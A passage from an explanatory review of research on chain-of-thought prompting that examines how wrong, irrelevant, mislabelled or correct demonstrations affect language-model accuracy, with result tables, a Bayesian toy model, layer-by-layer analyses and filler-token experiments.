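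Qwen2.5 can do without demonstrations, but this experiment doesn't show that strong models tolerate wrong reasoning, because it contains none. A row of "XXX" makes no claim and offers no method that a model could copy. By contrast, the rationale in which Leah's sister has 10 more chocolates is fluent, stays on topic and goes through a definite series of operations that a model could follow.

Demonstrations borrowed from other tasks can also look like wrong reasoning. Yang and colleagues had models solve GSM8K problems after reading correct demonstrations about dates, coin flips or the plausibility of sentences about sport. The models still did arithmetic, and some of the borrowed sets led to nearly the same accuracy as arithmetic demonstrations and much higher accuracy than zero-shot CoT.

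This result is compatible with the 2022 finding that irrelevant rationales eliminate the gain if a rationale needs to fit the question it comes with, and the topic of the new question matters much less. In the 2022 experiment, a question about Leah's chocolates came with a rationale about Patricia's hair, so the demonstration made no sense. A borrowed demonstration about basketball has nothing to do with the new question, but its rationale answers its own question correctly.

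The borrowed demonstrations also changed the models' style. Yang and colleagues found that the models used more connecting words, such as "so" and "therefore", and fewer verbs than with zero-shot CoT. Accuracy was highest with a moderate number of verbs. They suggest that the models had picked up a concise way of reasoning, but the prompts differed in too many respects for verb counts to establish this.

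Demonstrations may have helped here, though they did nothing for most models in the other study, because Yang and colleagues used base models for this experiment. Base models have had no instruction tuning, so they have more to learn from a prompt about what a reply should look like. Cheng and colleagues had excluded base models because the models often repeated themselves or ignored the request in early tests. Some of the benefit could again come from format.

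### A few wrong demonstrations and many

Yang and colleagues also wrote two kinds of incorrect demonstrations. In the first, they kept the correct rationale but changed the final answer, using a random number for GSM8K, a random date for the date questions, and the opposite answer for coin flips. In the second, they kept the correct answer but made the rationale wrong. For GSM8K, they swapped addition with subtraction and multiplication with division. If only the signs change, the Leah rationale becomes 32 − 42 = 74 and 74 + 35 = 39. For the date questions, they moved the dates by 30 days, and for coin flips, they changed who had flipped the coin.

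With four or five demonstrations, the wrong versions and the correct one led to about the same accuracy, which agrees with most of the results from 2022 and 2023. The team then used GPT-4 to help extend each set to 40 demonstrations. On GSM8K and the date questions, accuracy fell by about half with 40 demonstrations, whether the answers or the rationales were wrong.

The results differed on coin flips, where wrong answers led to the reversal described earlier but wrong rationales made little difference even at 40. Accuracy may have declined more gradually on GSM8K because the wrong answers there were random numbers, which, unlike reversed answers, contain no rule to learn. The coin-flip demonstrations with wrong rationales all still ended in the right answer, and with only two possible answers, the model could perhaps learn to give it without relying on the steps.

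In a case study, the team also recorded the probability the model assigned to each word it wrote. The probabilities were steady after correct demonstrations and fluctuated more after wrong ones. This suggests that errors can make a model's predictions less stable before they change its answers, but the evidence is a single case study.

So the widely repeated claim that invalid rationales do little harm depends on using only a few of them, and the original experiments used between three and eight. One explanation for why the number matters, covered in the next section, treats each demonstration as evidence about the task. Halved accuracy is a serious loss, but we would need the zero-shot score to tell whether 40 wrong demonstrations are worse than none.

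In an earlier study, *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024), Zhou, Tao and colleagues included that baseline and found severe damage from only three demonstrations. They inserted irrelevant facts or errors as extra steps in correct rationales and left everything else unchanged, including the right answer. Some tasks were unusual, such as addition in base 9, where a column carries once it reaches nine.

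One rationale correctly works out that 86 + 57 = 154 in base 9. Its spoiled version keeps all of the correct working but adds the sums 13 + 8 = 21 and 5 + 9 = 14. Both sums are true in base 10 but don't belong in a base-9 calculation, and the later steps don't use them.

The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo with a medium amount of interference, which for base 9 was about 4 insertions in 12 steps. The second task is to translate commands such as "turn around right" into a sequence of moves. The third is to work out family relations, such as who an aunt's sister's mother is.

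| Prompt | Base-9 addition (%) | Commands (%) | Family relations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 7.2 | 8.8 | 40.0 |
| Correct rationales | 46.4 | 32.7 | 45.7 |
| Irrelevant steps added | 30.3 | 25.1 | 42.3 |
| Inaccurate steps added | 10.1 | 26.1 | 33.4 |

On base-9 addition, the inaccurate steps removed nearly all of the improvement from demonstrations. When 6 of 14 steps were insertions, accuracy was 6.0%, slightly below the score with no demonstrations. On family relations, where correct demonstrations had added less than 6 points, even the medium level of inaccurate steps pushed accuracy below the no-demonstration score. But on the commands, inaccurate steps left 72% of the improvement intact and did no more harm than irrelevant ones. Google's Gemini Pro, a stronger model, started higher on base 9 and fell from 88.0% to about 21%.

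The damage grew with the number of demonstrations. At the highest level of inaccuracy, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 11.3% on base 9 with one demonstration and 5.7% with five. With correct rationales, the four extra demonstrations raised its score from about 25% to 50%.

These losses are much larger than those from invalid steps on GSM8K, probably because the model already knew ordinary arithmetic. It could hardly do base-9 addition without help, so it had to learn the procedure from the prompt, and the false steps corrupted that procedure. Zhou and colleagues' experiment with shuffled demonstrations supports this. When each base-9 question came with another question's rationale and answer, accuracy was 45.5%, almost the same as with the correct pairing. When only the rationales were swapped, it was 34.5%. Any correct base-9 addition, even under the wrong question, teaches the method more reliably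 than a matching rationale with false steps.

### Correct demonstrations that hurt

If wrong demonstrations lower a newer model's accuracy, the errors may not be the cause, since correct demonstrations can lower it too. DeepSeek evaluates its R1 model without demonstrations because it found that they can reduce performance, and OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models recommends against chain-of-thought prompts.

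Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested whether better demonstrations would solve the problem. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar examples from a collection of 114,000 questions with long, high-quality solutions. They tested three Qwen3 models and two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The two DeepSeek models had therefore learned from solutions in the same style as the demonstrations. In the baseline, the models were given no demonstrations but still wrote out their reasoning.

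All five models did worse with the demonstrations on both GPQA Diamond, a selection of the hardest GPQA questions, and the 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. On AIME, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, accuracy fell by 1 to 5% with one demonstration and 4 to 8% with three. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so its smaller losses amount to at most a couple of questions, but chance is unlikely to explain a decline in every model on both tests.

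The team proposes two causes. The first is that a model mistakes a similar question for the same one and copies from its solution. In their example, the test question is about multiples of 22 formed from the digits 1 to 8. The demonstration uses the same digits to make two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and splits them into two groups that each add up to around 18. The model then concluded that in the test question, the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18, which the researchers present as a mistake.

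That conclusion is correct if each digit appears once. The digits 1 to 8 add up to 36. For the number to be divisible by 11, the difference between the two sums must be a multiple of 11, and it must also be even because the total is even. The only candidates are 0 and 22. A difference of 22 would require sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10. The difference is therefore 0, and both sums are 18. The model may well have copied the idea without justifying it, and it still had to make sure the last digit was even. But the example is weak evidence that copying caused a mistake.

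The second proposed cause is a failure to adapt a useful method. A demonstration listed the pairs of neighbours that a rule excluded. The test question was about choosing chairs so that no chosen chair had two chosen neighbours, which excludes three in a row but allows two. The model instead applied the stricter rule that no two chosen chairs could be adjacent. This mistake looks as much like copying as like a failure to learn.

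Wang, Liang and colleagues also tried removing the demonstration after the model had written its chain of thought, so that it answered after reading only the question and its own chain. The model did better than when the demonstration stayed in the prompt throughout, but worse than when there had never been one. In terms of the two probabilities introduced earlier, the demonstration no longer affected the step from the chain to the answer, so the remaining loss must have come from the chain itself.

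Finally, the team had models compare the two questions, extract a general strategy from the demonstration, and solve the test question without seeing the original solution. The 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score rose from 42.0% to 48.0%, above its score without demonstrations. But this method takes several passes over each question. The same model scored 46.7% without demonstrations when it answered three times and the most common answer counted, so most of the improvement may have come from the extra computation.

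Correct demonstrations can also mislead on far simpler tasks. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 examples of film-review sentences and asked whether a new one was positive or negative. They then edited the examples, for instance by changing "can" to "can't" in "I can say that this film is wonderful", and updated the labels so that every example was still correct. With all 32 examples edited, the accuracy of Llama 2 7B fell from 96.4% to 56.9%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 98.2% to 66.0%. Neutral statements, such as that the sun rises in the east, reduced accuracy much less. The researchers attribute the drop to the many negations, which suggest a rule that the apparent sentiment should be reversed. The model then applies this rule to ordinary sentences.

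The largest versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, the newest models in the study, were almost unaffected. Smaller versions of both still lost some accuracy.

Qiu and colleagues ran a similar test on logic puzzles from a dataset called ProverQA, with eight demonstrations that included correct rationales. They added distracting facts to the questions in the demonstrations and shuffled the order of the premises. The rationales and answers stayed the same, so this was again a test of altered questions and not of wrong reasoning. These are the results for the hardest puzzles:

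| Model | No demonstrations (%) | Original demonstrations (%) | All questions altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 59.3 | 75.2 | 71.5 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 61.5 | 70.2 | 70.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 73.3 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |

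The first two columns are better evidence of whether newer models benefit than the last one is. Qwen2.5 72B, which gained almost nothing from demonstrations in arithmetic, gained 16 points here. Among the newest models, two gained 5 to 9 points and two lost a little. The conclusion that strong models don't need demonstrations is therefore best supported for the familiar mathematics on which Cheng and colleagues tested it. Some of the gains on logic puzzles may come from learning how to present an answer, as gains on GSM8K did before the correction.

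None of these studies tested a 2026 frontier reasoning model on invalid rationales without telling it that they were wrong. Qiu and colleagues used recent models but only correct demonstrations, and Wang, Liang and colleagues also gave their reasoning models only correct demonstrations. Yang and colleagues used wrong rationales, but with older open models that had not been trained in long reasoning. The closest evidence suggests, by extrapolation, that a few invalid rationales would neither help nor harm a strong model much on familiar arithmetic, and that the risk of harm is greater when the task is new to the model or when there are many demonstrations.

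### Wrong reasoning labelled as wrong

Wrong reasoning can also help a model if the prompt identifies it as wrong. In an ordinary demonstration, the rationale appears where the model's own chain of thought will go, so an invalid rationale is presented as one to imitate. Labelling it as wrong makes the demonstration accurate and shows the model a mistake to avoid.

Chia and colleagues called this contrastive chain of thought. Each of their demonstrations had a question, a correct explanation, and another headed "Wrong Explanation". One question asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week. The correct explanation multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6, then 6 by 2 to get 12, and 12 by 52 to get 624. The wrong one contains the same three equations in a different order, so that James writes 624 pages to each friend every week but only 12 pages a year.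 For the new question, the model wrote its own steps under the heading used for the correct explanations.

The team tried five kinds of wrong explanation with GPT-3.5 Turbo, based on the categories from the 2022 study of Leah's chocolates.

| Demonstrations | GSM8K (%) | Bamboogle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rationale only | 69.2 | 40.8 |
| With invalid steps, labelled wrong | 76.0 | 45.6 |
| With disordered numbers or names, labelled wrong | 79.6 | 53.6 |
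| With disordered language, labelled wrong | 78.8 | 52.8 |
| With irrelevant numbers or names, labelled wrong | 79.8 | 48.8 |
| With irrelevant language, labelled wrong | 80.2 | 49.6 |

All five kinds raised accuracy, and their ranking is nearly the reverse of the ranking for unlabelled rationales. Irrelevant and disordered content did the most harm in 2022, but with a label it helped more than invalid steps did, perhaps because the contrast with a correct solution is easier to see. The differences among the last four rows on GSM8K are too small to be meaningful with 500 questions.

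Chia and colleagues then generated wrong explanations automatically by shuffling the numbers and names in correct ones. Contrastive prompts, which include both kinds of explanation, beat correct explanations alone on all seven datasets, by 4 to 16 points. Some of the larger gains are smaller when measured against prompts with bare answers. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, contrastive prompts scored 81.6%, 14 points above correct explanations alone but 12 above bare answers. The gaps differ because correct explanations alone had made the model slightly worse.

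The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the contrastive prompts were also longer than the ordinary ones and included a correct explanation with each wrong one. To isolate it, a researcher would also have to show the same pairs of explanations without saying which was wrong.

Zhou and colleagues used a similar contrast to repair their base-9 demonstrations. They showed GPT-3.5 Turbo one clean demonstration and one with inserted errors, told it that the second explanation was faulty, and asked it to correct that one. They kept the rewritten rationales that still reached the original answer, used them as demonstrations, and took a vote over several attempts at the new question. When the original demonstrations were at the highest level of inaccuracy, this raised the model's accuracy from 6.0% to 48.4%. Voting alone reached only 7.5%, and a contrastive prompt with the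 clean demonstration but no rewriting reached 30.7%. Most of the recovery therefore depended on giving the model a correct example and having it remove the errors from the faulty demonstrations before using them.

A label may be enough even without an explanation of the error. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) used real mistakes from weaker models instead of shuffled text. One of their examples asks for the calories in a box of 4 bags, each with 20 cookies of 20 calories. The incorrect answer divides the 400 calories in a bag by 4 to get 100. The correct one multiplies 80 cookies by 20 calories to get 1,600. Some prompts contained only the two labelled answers, while others also included GPT-4's explanation of the error.

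The team tested seven models on four sets of mathematical problems. The models had to solve new problems, correct wrong answers, and judge whether answers or single steps were right. The labelled pairs without explanations beat correct rationales alone in 85% of the combinations of model, dataset and task, and beat the pairs with explanations in 88%. Surprisingly, the explanations of errors, which are expensive to produce, seemed to make results slightly worse. The researchers suggest that the explanations impose unnecessary constraints.

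For solving new problems, which is what CoT prompting is for, the benefit was smaller and averaged 1.6 points over correct rationales. On GSM8K, Cohere's refreshed Command R+ rose from 75.6% to 86.3%, but the original Command R fell from 63.1% to 60.5%. Two stronger models, Llama 3 70B and WizardLM, already scored above 91% and gained 1.5 and 0.2 points.

Alazraki and colleagues also tested whether the extra length of the prompts explained the advantage. They replaced the eight labelled pairs with 14 correct solutions of about the same total length. The labelled pairs still did better in over 80% of cases across all tasks, and the team concludes that the mistakes themselves caused the advantage. The GSM8K results for solving new problems support this conclusion much less clearly. The refreshed Command R+ scored 85.2% with the 14 correct solutions, so correct solutions alone produced nearly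 all of its 10.7-point improvement. Command R, its refreshed version and WizardLM did better with the 14 correct solutions than with the labelled mistakes.

The mistakes were more useful when the task was to find or fix an error. When models corrected wrong answers, they scored an average of 4.4 points higher with labelled pairs than with correct rationales. When they had to explain their verdicts on GSM8K answers, human raters gave the explanations an average of 0.98 out of 2 with labelled pairs, 1.01 with pairs whose errors were explained, and 0.68 with correct rationales alone. Labelled mistakes should help most on this kind of task, since a prompt with only correct solutions contains no examples of errors.

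## What a wrong demonstration can still teach

It is harder to see why wrong reasoning would help when nothing in the prompt marks it as wrong. Three explanations are possible even if the model's written steps fully show how it reaches its answers.

The format explanation is that demonstrations show what a reply should look like, with several steps followed by an answer. If that is all they do, the content of the steps shouldn't matter, and every kind of wrong rationale should work about as well as a valid one.

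According to the surviving-content explanation, a wrong rationale helps because much of it is still right. The nonsense about Leah's sister starts from the correct numbers, stays about chocolates, and ends in 39. This explanation predicts that accuracy falls as more of the correct material disappears, and that a rationale with nothing correct in it does not help.

The prior-ability explanation is that the model learned to solve such problems in training, and the demonstrations only call up that ability. If so, errors in the demonstrations should do little harm on familiar tasks and more on unfamiliar ones, and the model's own steps should be sound even when those in the prompt are not. Wang and colleagues combine this with a broad version of the format explanation, suggesting that the ability comes from training while the demonstrations lead the model to write orderly steps that are relevant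 to the question.

### The test of irrelevant rationales

The experiments on text-davinci-002 can help to separate these explanations, because each kind of spoiled demonstration preserves different things.

| Demonstration | Has steps | Facts from its own question | Sums its question needs | Right answer | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | No | No | No | Yes | 15.4 |
| Invalid steps | Yes | Yes | No | Usually | 39.5 |
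| Disordered steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.1 |
| Irrelevant wording | Yes | Numbers only | Yes | Yes | 32.8 |
| Irrelevant numbers | Yes | People and objects only | No | No | 27.5 |
| Irrelevant wording and numbers | Yes | No | No | No | 11.0 |

Format alone does not explain these scores. The last five rows all have steps followed by an answer, yet their scores range from 11.0% to 39.5%.

The surviving-content explanation fits the last row better. Wholly irrelevant rationales contain nothing correct about their questions, while answer-only demonstrations give the right answers, so the explanation predicts that the irrelevant rationales will score below the answer-only baseline. But it does not easily explain the result for disordered steps. These keep every fact, both sums and the answer, yet score far lower than invalid steps, which lack the necessary sums. The explanation works only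 if the order of the steps also counts as content.

Prior ability doesn't predict the result in the last row by itself, because the model has the same ability whatever the prompt contains. We must also assume that a prompt can elicit the wrong behaviour. The model's chains of thought support this assumption. Most of those written after wholly irrelevant demonstrations strayed from the question. When the demonstrations used irrelevant numbers, the chains included less than 60% of the numbers in the new question, compared with around 80% for other prompts. The model seems to have imitated the mismatch between question and rationale in the demonstrations.

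There is weaker evidence that irrelevant rationales score below bare answers than that they lose the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. The drop below bare answers was about 35 questions out of 800, and it occurred only on text-davinci-002. On text-davinci-003 and PaLM, irrelevant rationales scored about a point above bare answers, and on Bamboogle text-davinci-002 scored 23.9 with them and 20.6 without. An explanation therefore has to account for why irrelevant rationales help so little, but not necessarily for why they would lower accuracy.

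### Inferring the task

In-context learning is the general name for what models do with examples in a prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) makes the idea of calling up an ability more precise by proposing that the model infers what kind of text it is reading. In the paper's example, the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". A model that has read many biographies will continue with "Polish", because biographies often give a nationality after a name.

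In a slightly simplified form, their equation is:

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | task, prompt) · P(task | prompt)

The sum runs over every task the model learned in training, with each task's prediction weighted by the task's probability given the prompt. With n demonstrations, the weight of a rival task relative to the true one is proportional to exp(n·r), where r is the average log ratio of each demonstration's probability under the rival task to its probability under the true one. If the rival fits the demonstrations worse, r is negative and the rival's relative weight shrinks exponentially as n grows.

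Xie and colleagues proved that a model will infer the true task if each demonstration carries enough information about it to outweigh the confusion from joining unrelated examples. The joins are confusing because ordinary text rarely goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Both the questions and the answers carry information about the task, and longer demonstrations carry more. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training text perfectly, that a fairly simple random process generated that text, and that the text included the task.

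The researchers then trained small networks on artificial text built from five tasks. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples, but the networks failed on tasks that were absent from training. In some settings, they did worse with a few examples than with none. The researchers suggest that the prompt's unnatural structure interfered with the networks' predictions, which could be one reason correct demonstrations sometimes make larger models less accurate.

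The following toy case applies the theory to wrong reasoning. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose there are only two tasks, to continue with valid reasoning or with invalid reasoning. Valid solutions are much more common in training text, so the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in their favour. Each wrong demonstration is twice as probable if the task is invalid reasoning, so it halves those odds:

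odds for valid reasoning = 1,000 / 2ⁿ

| Wrong demonstrations (n) | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 for valid reasoning |
| 4 | about 62 to 1 for valid reasoning |
| 8 | about 4 to 1 for valid reasoning |
| 10 | about even |
| 40 | about 1.1 billion to 1 for invalid reasoning |

This roughly matches what Yang and colleagues found on GSM8K, where a few wrong demonstrations did little harm but 40 did a lot. The toy case also shows how a model could be given several invalid rationales and still write valid steps, as text-davinci-002 did.

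But the toy case predicts that 40 wrong demonstrations would eliminate valid reasoning, and the model kept about half of its accuracy. The fit would be better if each demonstration changed the odds by a factor of 1.19 instead of 2. The odds would then still be about 500 to 1 after four demonstrations and would fall to 1 to 1 after 40. However, two observations are easy to match when the factor can be chosen freely. The adjusted version also puts most of the decline in the last ten demonstrations, whereas Yang and colleagues describe the decline from wrong answers on GSM8K as gradual.

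The toy case leaves out several things that probably matter. For example, it gives every error the same weight, although a solution about Patricia's hair is a far less likely reply to a question about chocolates than a solution with a bad step. If each irrelevant rationale changed the odds by a factor of 10, eight of them would make irrelevant reasoning 100,000 times as probable as relevant reasoning. The theory can explain why irrelevance destroys the gain, but only if this factor is large. Researchers could check whether it is by measuring the probability a model assigns to each kind of rationale.

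The starting odds should also depend on the task. Three demonstrations with inaccurate steps were enough to ruin GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance on base-9 addition, which it could hardly do without help. If the odds for valid reasoning had started at 2 to 1, three wrong demonstrations would have reversed them to 4 to 1 against.

Adding demonstrations also lengthens the prompt, which can itself reduce accuracy. In one experiment in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random demonstrations with ones retrieved from the training data reduced accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. Using fewer retrieved demonstrations, to match the original prompt's length, restored accuracy. Length alone can't explain the losses that Yang and colleagues found, because the performance gap between wrong and correct demonstrations widened as they added more of both.

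There is also evidence against the theory itself. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a finding that language models violate the martingale property. A system has this property if its predictions do not drift in any direction, on average, as it reads data generated from them. A system that updates by Bayes' rule must have it when the order of the data carries no information. At best, then, models approximate Bayesian inference. Even in the small networks that Xie and colleagues trained on artificial text, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 points depending on the order of the same four examples.

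### Wrong demonstrations layer by layer

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked inside language models to see where wrong demonstrations take effect. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words. The researchers converted the model's state after each layer directly into an answer, skipping the remaining layers.

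They tested 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters on 14 text-classification datasets. The prompts had up to 40 demonstrations. In one set of prompts, all the labels were correct, and in the other they were consistently swapped, so every text of one kind had the same wrong label.

In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and swapped labels. The two diverged at a certain depth, after which accuracy with swapped labels declined. This depth depended on the model but hardly on the dataset. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, it was between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets.

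Removing the effect of every layer after the 16th raised GPT-J's accuracy with swapped labels from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered its accuracy with correct labels only from 65.5% to 64.0%. Halawi and colleagues call it overthinking when later layers make the answer worse. The recovery was only partial, and a similar change gained less than 3 points on GPT2-XL and less than 1 on GPT-NeoX.

Most of the harm in GPT-J came from attention heads in the later layers. The researchers looked for heads that attend to earlier texts of the same kind as the new one and copy their labels. In a toy task where the examples label vegetables as "sport", such a head processes "beet" by attending to "sport" after "tomato" and "garlic", which makes "sport" a more likely answer. Disabling the five heads that best fitted this description reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and swapped labels by an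 average of 38.9%, while disabling five random heads had little effect.

These results support the prior-ability explanation for familiar tasks. The model is closer to the right answer partway through its layers than at the end, and the demonstrations pull it away. But the experiment used labels, not rationales. A label is easy to copy because it is one of a few words that recur throughout the prompt. The 45 − 6 in the Leah rationale occurs once and has no obvious counterpart in a problem about apples. This could be why a few invalid rationales do less harm than swapped labels, though Halawi and colleagues did not test it.

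Later work complicates the copying account. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that the heads that matter most for learning from examples carry a compact representation of the task. As models get larger, disabling the simple copying heads comes to have little more effect than disabling random heads. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) separates heads that identify the task and its possible labels from heads that steer towards the right label. Disabling the first group made the model fail to recognise the task, while disabling the second mainly reduced accuracy. This division resembles the one between format and content, and suggests that a demonstration can convey one without the other.

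*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports an extreme case of learning the format. After eight descriptions all labelled "cat", six small models almost always labelled a description of a dog "cat" too. When the labels were different nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". The models apparently took the words in the label position as the only possible answers.

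Liu argues that this contradicts the Bayesian theory, which should treat assorted nonsense as uninformative. But nonsense labels are good evidence for a task whose answers are nonsense words. Liu also points out that an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell suddenly from 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" to 0% when all eight were. But the eighth "cat" replaced the only "dog" label, which was the only evidence in the prompt that "dog" was a possible answer, so a Bayesian system would also change abruptly at that point.

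Liu reports that in Llama 3.2 1B, the middle layers favoured the right answer nearly 100% of the time and the upper layers then overrode it. This resembles overthinking, but every test item in that comparison described a dog, so middle layers that leaned towards "dog" whatever the description would get the same score. Liu's result in Pythia-1B, another small model, is stronger. Replacing the attention outputs of three layers with those from a prompt with balanced labels raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, almost the 0.443 that the balanced prompt itself produced.

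When a model can't do a task without demonstrations, a single wrong one can greatly reduce its accuracy. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) had four models infer an arithmetic operation, or the meanings of invented words, from up to eight examples. Making one example wrong reduced accuracy by an average of 16 points and by as much as 58. When this turned a right answer on the arithmetic task into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B's new answer followed the corrupted example's rule 81% of the time.

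Both rules were detectable in the early and middle layers, but a clear preference between them emerged only in layers near the end. Jiao and colleagues found heads at both stages that contributed to the errors. Disabling a few of them improved performance by up to 11% in relative terms, but by less than 2% in Qwen3-4B.

The prior-ability explanation predicts this result when the model has no ability to fall back on. The result fits the Bayesian theory poorly, because seven correct examples should easily outweigh one wrong one. The damage also depended on where the wrong example appeared, although all the examples were equally informative.

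### Length and format

Another possibility is that rationales help because they are long. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, lengthened the rationales in demonstrations and concluded that length matters more than accuracy. They used GPT-4 to add steps that restated the question, explained its words, summarised progress, wrote an equation or checked the answer. These are the GSM8K results for GPT-3.5 Turbo:

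| Prompt | Original (%) | With more steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step", no demonstrations | 64.1 | 76.1 |
| Handwritten rationales | 64.7 | 70.1 |
| Rationales written by a model | 65.8 | 78.8 |

In the first row, the researchers added "you must think more steps" to the request and gave no demonstrations. This gained 12 points, more than the longer handwritten rationales did, so much of the benefit may come from the model itself writing more. The figures also somewhat overstate the benefit, because the team reports the number of steps that worked best on each dataset. Even so, the longer handwritten rationales lowered accuracy on SingleEq, a set of simple word problems, from 92.1% to 89.0%.

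There is only weak evidence that wrong rationales work if they are long enough, because each wrong demonstration contained just one error. In one, Joan has 10 books and Tom has 38, and the rationale first gives 10 + 8 = 48, then 10 + 38 = 48. The correct sum follows the wrong one, so almost all of the content is still correct. Jin and colleagues found that a single error often made the rest of the chain wrong on problems like the coin flips, where each step depends on the one before.

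Another test changed the numbers in the demonstrations so that the questions and rationales no longer matched. On GSM8K, accuracy with handwritten rationales fell only from 64.7% to 62.1%. But simply asking for steps, without any rationales, had scored 64.1%, so the original rationales had provided almost no gain for the mismatch to remove.

The experiment also doesn't separate length from format. Checking an answer or writing an equation adds no facts about the problem, but it shows the model a useful way to work. Jin and colleagues also had GPT-4 merge neighbouring sentences without losing information, and accuracy fell to about the level of prompts without demonstrations. That is better evidence that the facts alone aren't enough, though merging sentences reduces the number of separate steps as well as the length. A cleaner test would add text that contains no reasoning, as experiments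 with filler tokens do.

Existing results show that length alone isn't enough. The rationale about Patricia's hair is longer than the valid one about Leah's chocolates, yet rationales like it removed the whole gain. Longer chains from the model don't reliably help either. With the short and long demonstrations from Yang and colleagues, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B scored 83.2% on GSM8K when its replies averaged 117 tokens (words or parts of words), 82.2% at 401 tokens, 89.5% at 681 and 85.3% at 893.

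## Whether the content of the model's own steps matters

The nonsensical reasoning about Leah's sister in the prompt led text-davinci-002 to write steps, and writing steps raised its accuracy. The model's steps were usually sound, which may be why they helped. But they may also have helped by giving the model more text to process before answering. In that case, a row of dots should work as well as reasoning, which would also explain why the rationales in the prompt didn't have to make sense.

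### What extra tokens add

A language model writes one token at a time, adding each new token to the end of the text and then processing the longer text to produce the next one (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through the same fixed stack of layers.

Suppose a transformer has 50 layers and must answer immediately after reading the question. If each layer counts as one step, its calculation can contain at most 50 steps that depend on one another. Adding 100 dots between the question and the answer lets the model work on different parts of the problem at different dots and combine the results when it answers. But each dot passes through the same 50 layers, and results only move from lower layers to higher ones, so the dots add parallel computation without allowing a sequence of more than 50 dependent steps.

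Writing an intermediate result adds both. Once the model has written 74 as the total number of chocolates, that number enters at the bottom of the stack, and the model has all 50 layers again to subtract 35 from it. With n written tokens, the longest possible sequence of dependent steps grows from 50 to 50 × (n + 1). But each token carries little information back to the bottom. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it can carry at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits.

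Filler tokens should therefore help with problems that split into independent parts, such as checking whether any three numbers in a long list add up to zero. They should help much less when each step needs the result of the one before.

In Wei and colleagues' original 2022 experiments, models that wrote dots in place of equations did about as well as they did with answer-only prompting. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that filler can work in principle. They trained small transformers on algorithmic tasks that suit parallel computation. On these tasks, models that wrote dots could match models that wrote a chain of thought, while models that answered immediately failed. But the models learned to use the dots only with special training. On ordinary questions and mathematics problems, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler. *LLMs are (mostly) not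 helped by filler tokens*, a post about work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also reports no gain for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, with filler such as "a b c d e".

Most of the older experiments with wrong demonstrations used models of that generation. If filler did not help those models, extra tokens alone are unlikely to explain why invalid rationales helped them.

Newer models can use filler to some extent. In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, published by Redwood Research, tested several recent models on fairly easy competition mathematics problems, which they had to answer without a chain of thought. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the problems with no filler and 51% when the prompt included text like "Filler: 1 2 3 ..." before the answer. A gain that large would arise by chance less than once in a million times. Repeating the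 problem many times raised accuracy by the same amount.

Extra parallel computation would explain the gains from both filler and repetition. The filler could also signal that the problem deserves care, although different kinds of filler would probably send different signals, and they worked about equally well. Repetition has a separate advantage. A transformer processes text from left to right, so it can use the last words of a problem to interpret the first ones only when the problem is repeated.

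### Training on irrelevant steps

Some researchers have trained models to write meaningless steps. Training changes a model much more than prompting, which leaves the model's earlier abilities intact. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of examples with only irrelevant steps has to learn to produce the right answer despite them. These experiments can show whether steps have to make sense to be useful, but they don't directly explain why wrong demonstrations in a prompt help.

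Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. In the normal training data, each maze came with a trace, a log of how a standard search algorithm called A* solved it, followed by the path. For each cell n, A* calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. It repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest f and adds that cell's neighbours to its list of candidates. The trace records each of these operations, so a program can check whether a trace that a model writes is a valid search of its maze.

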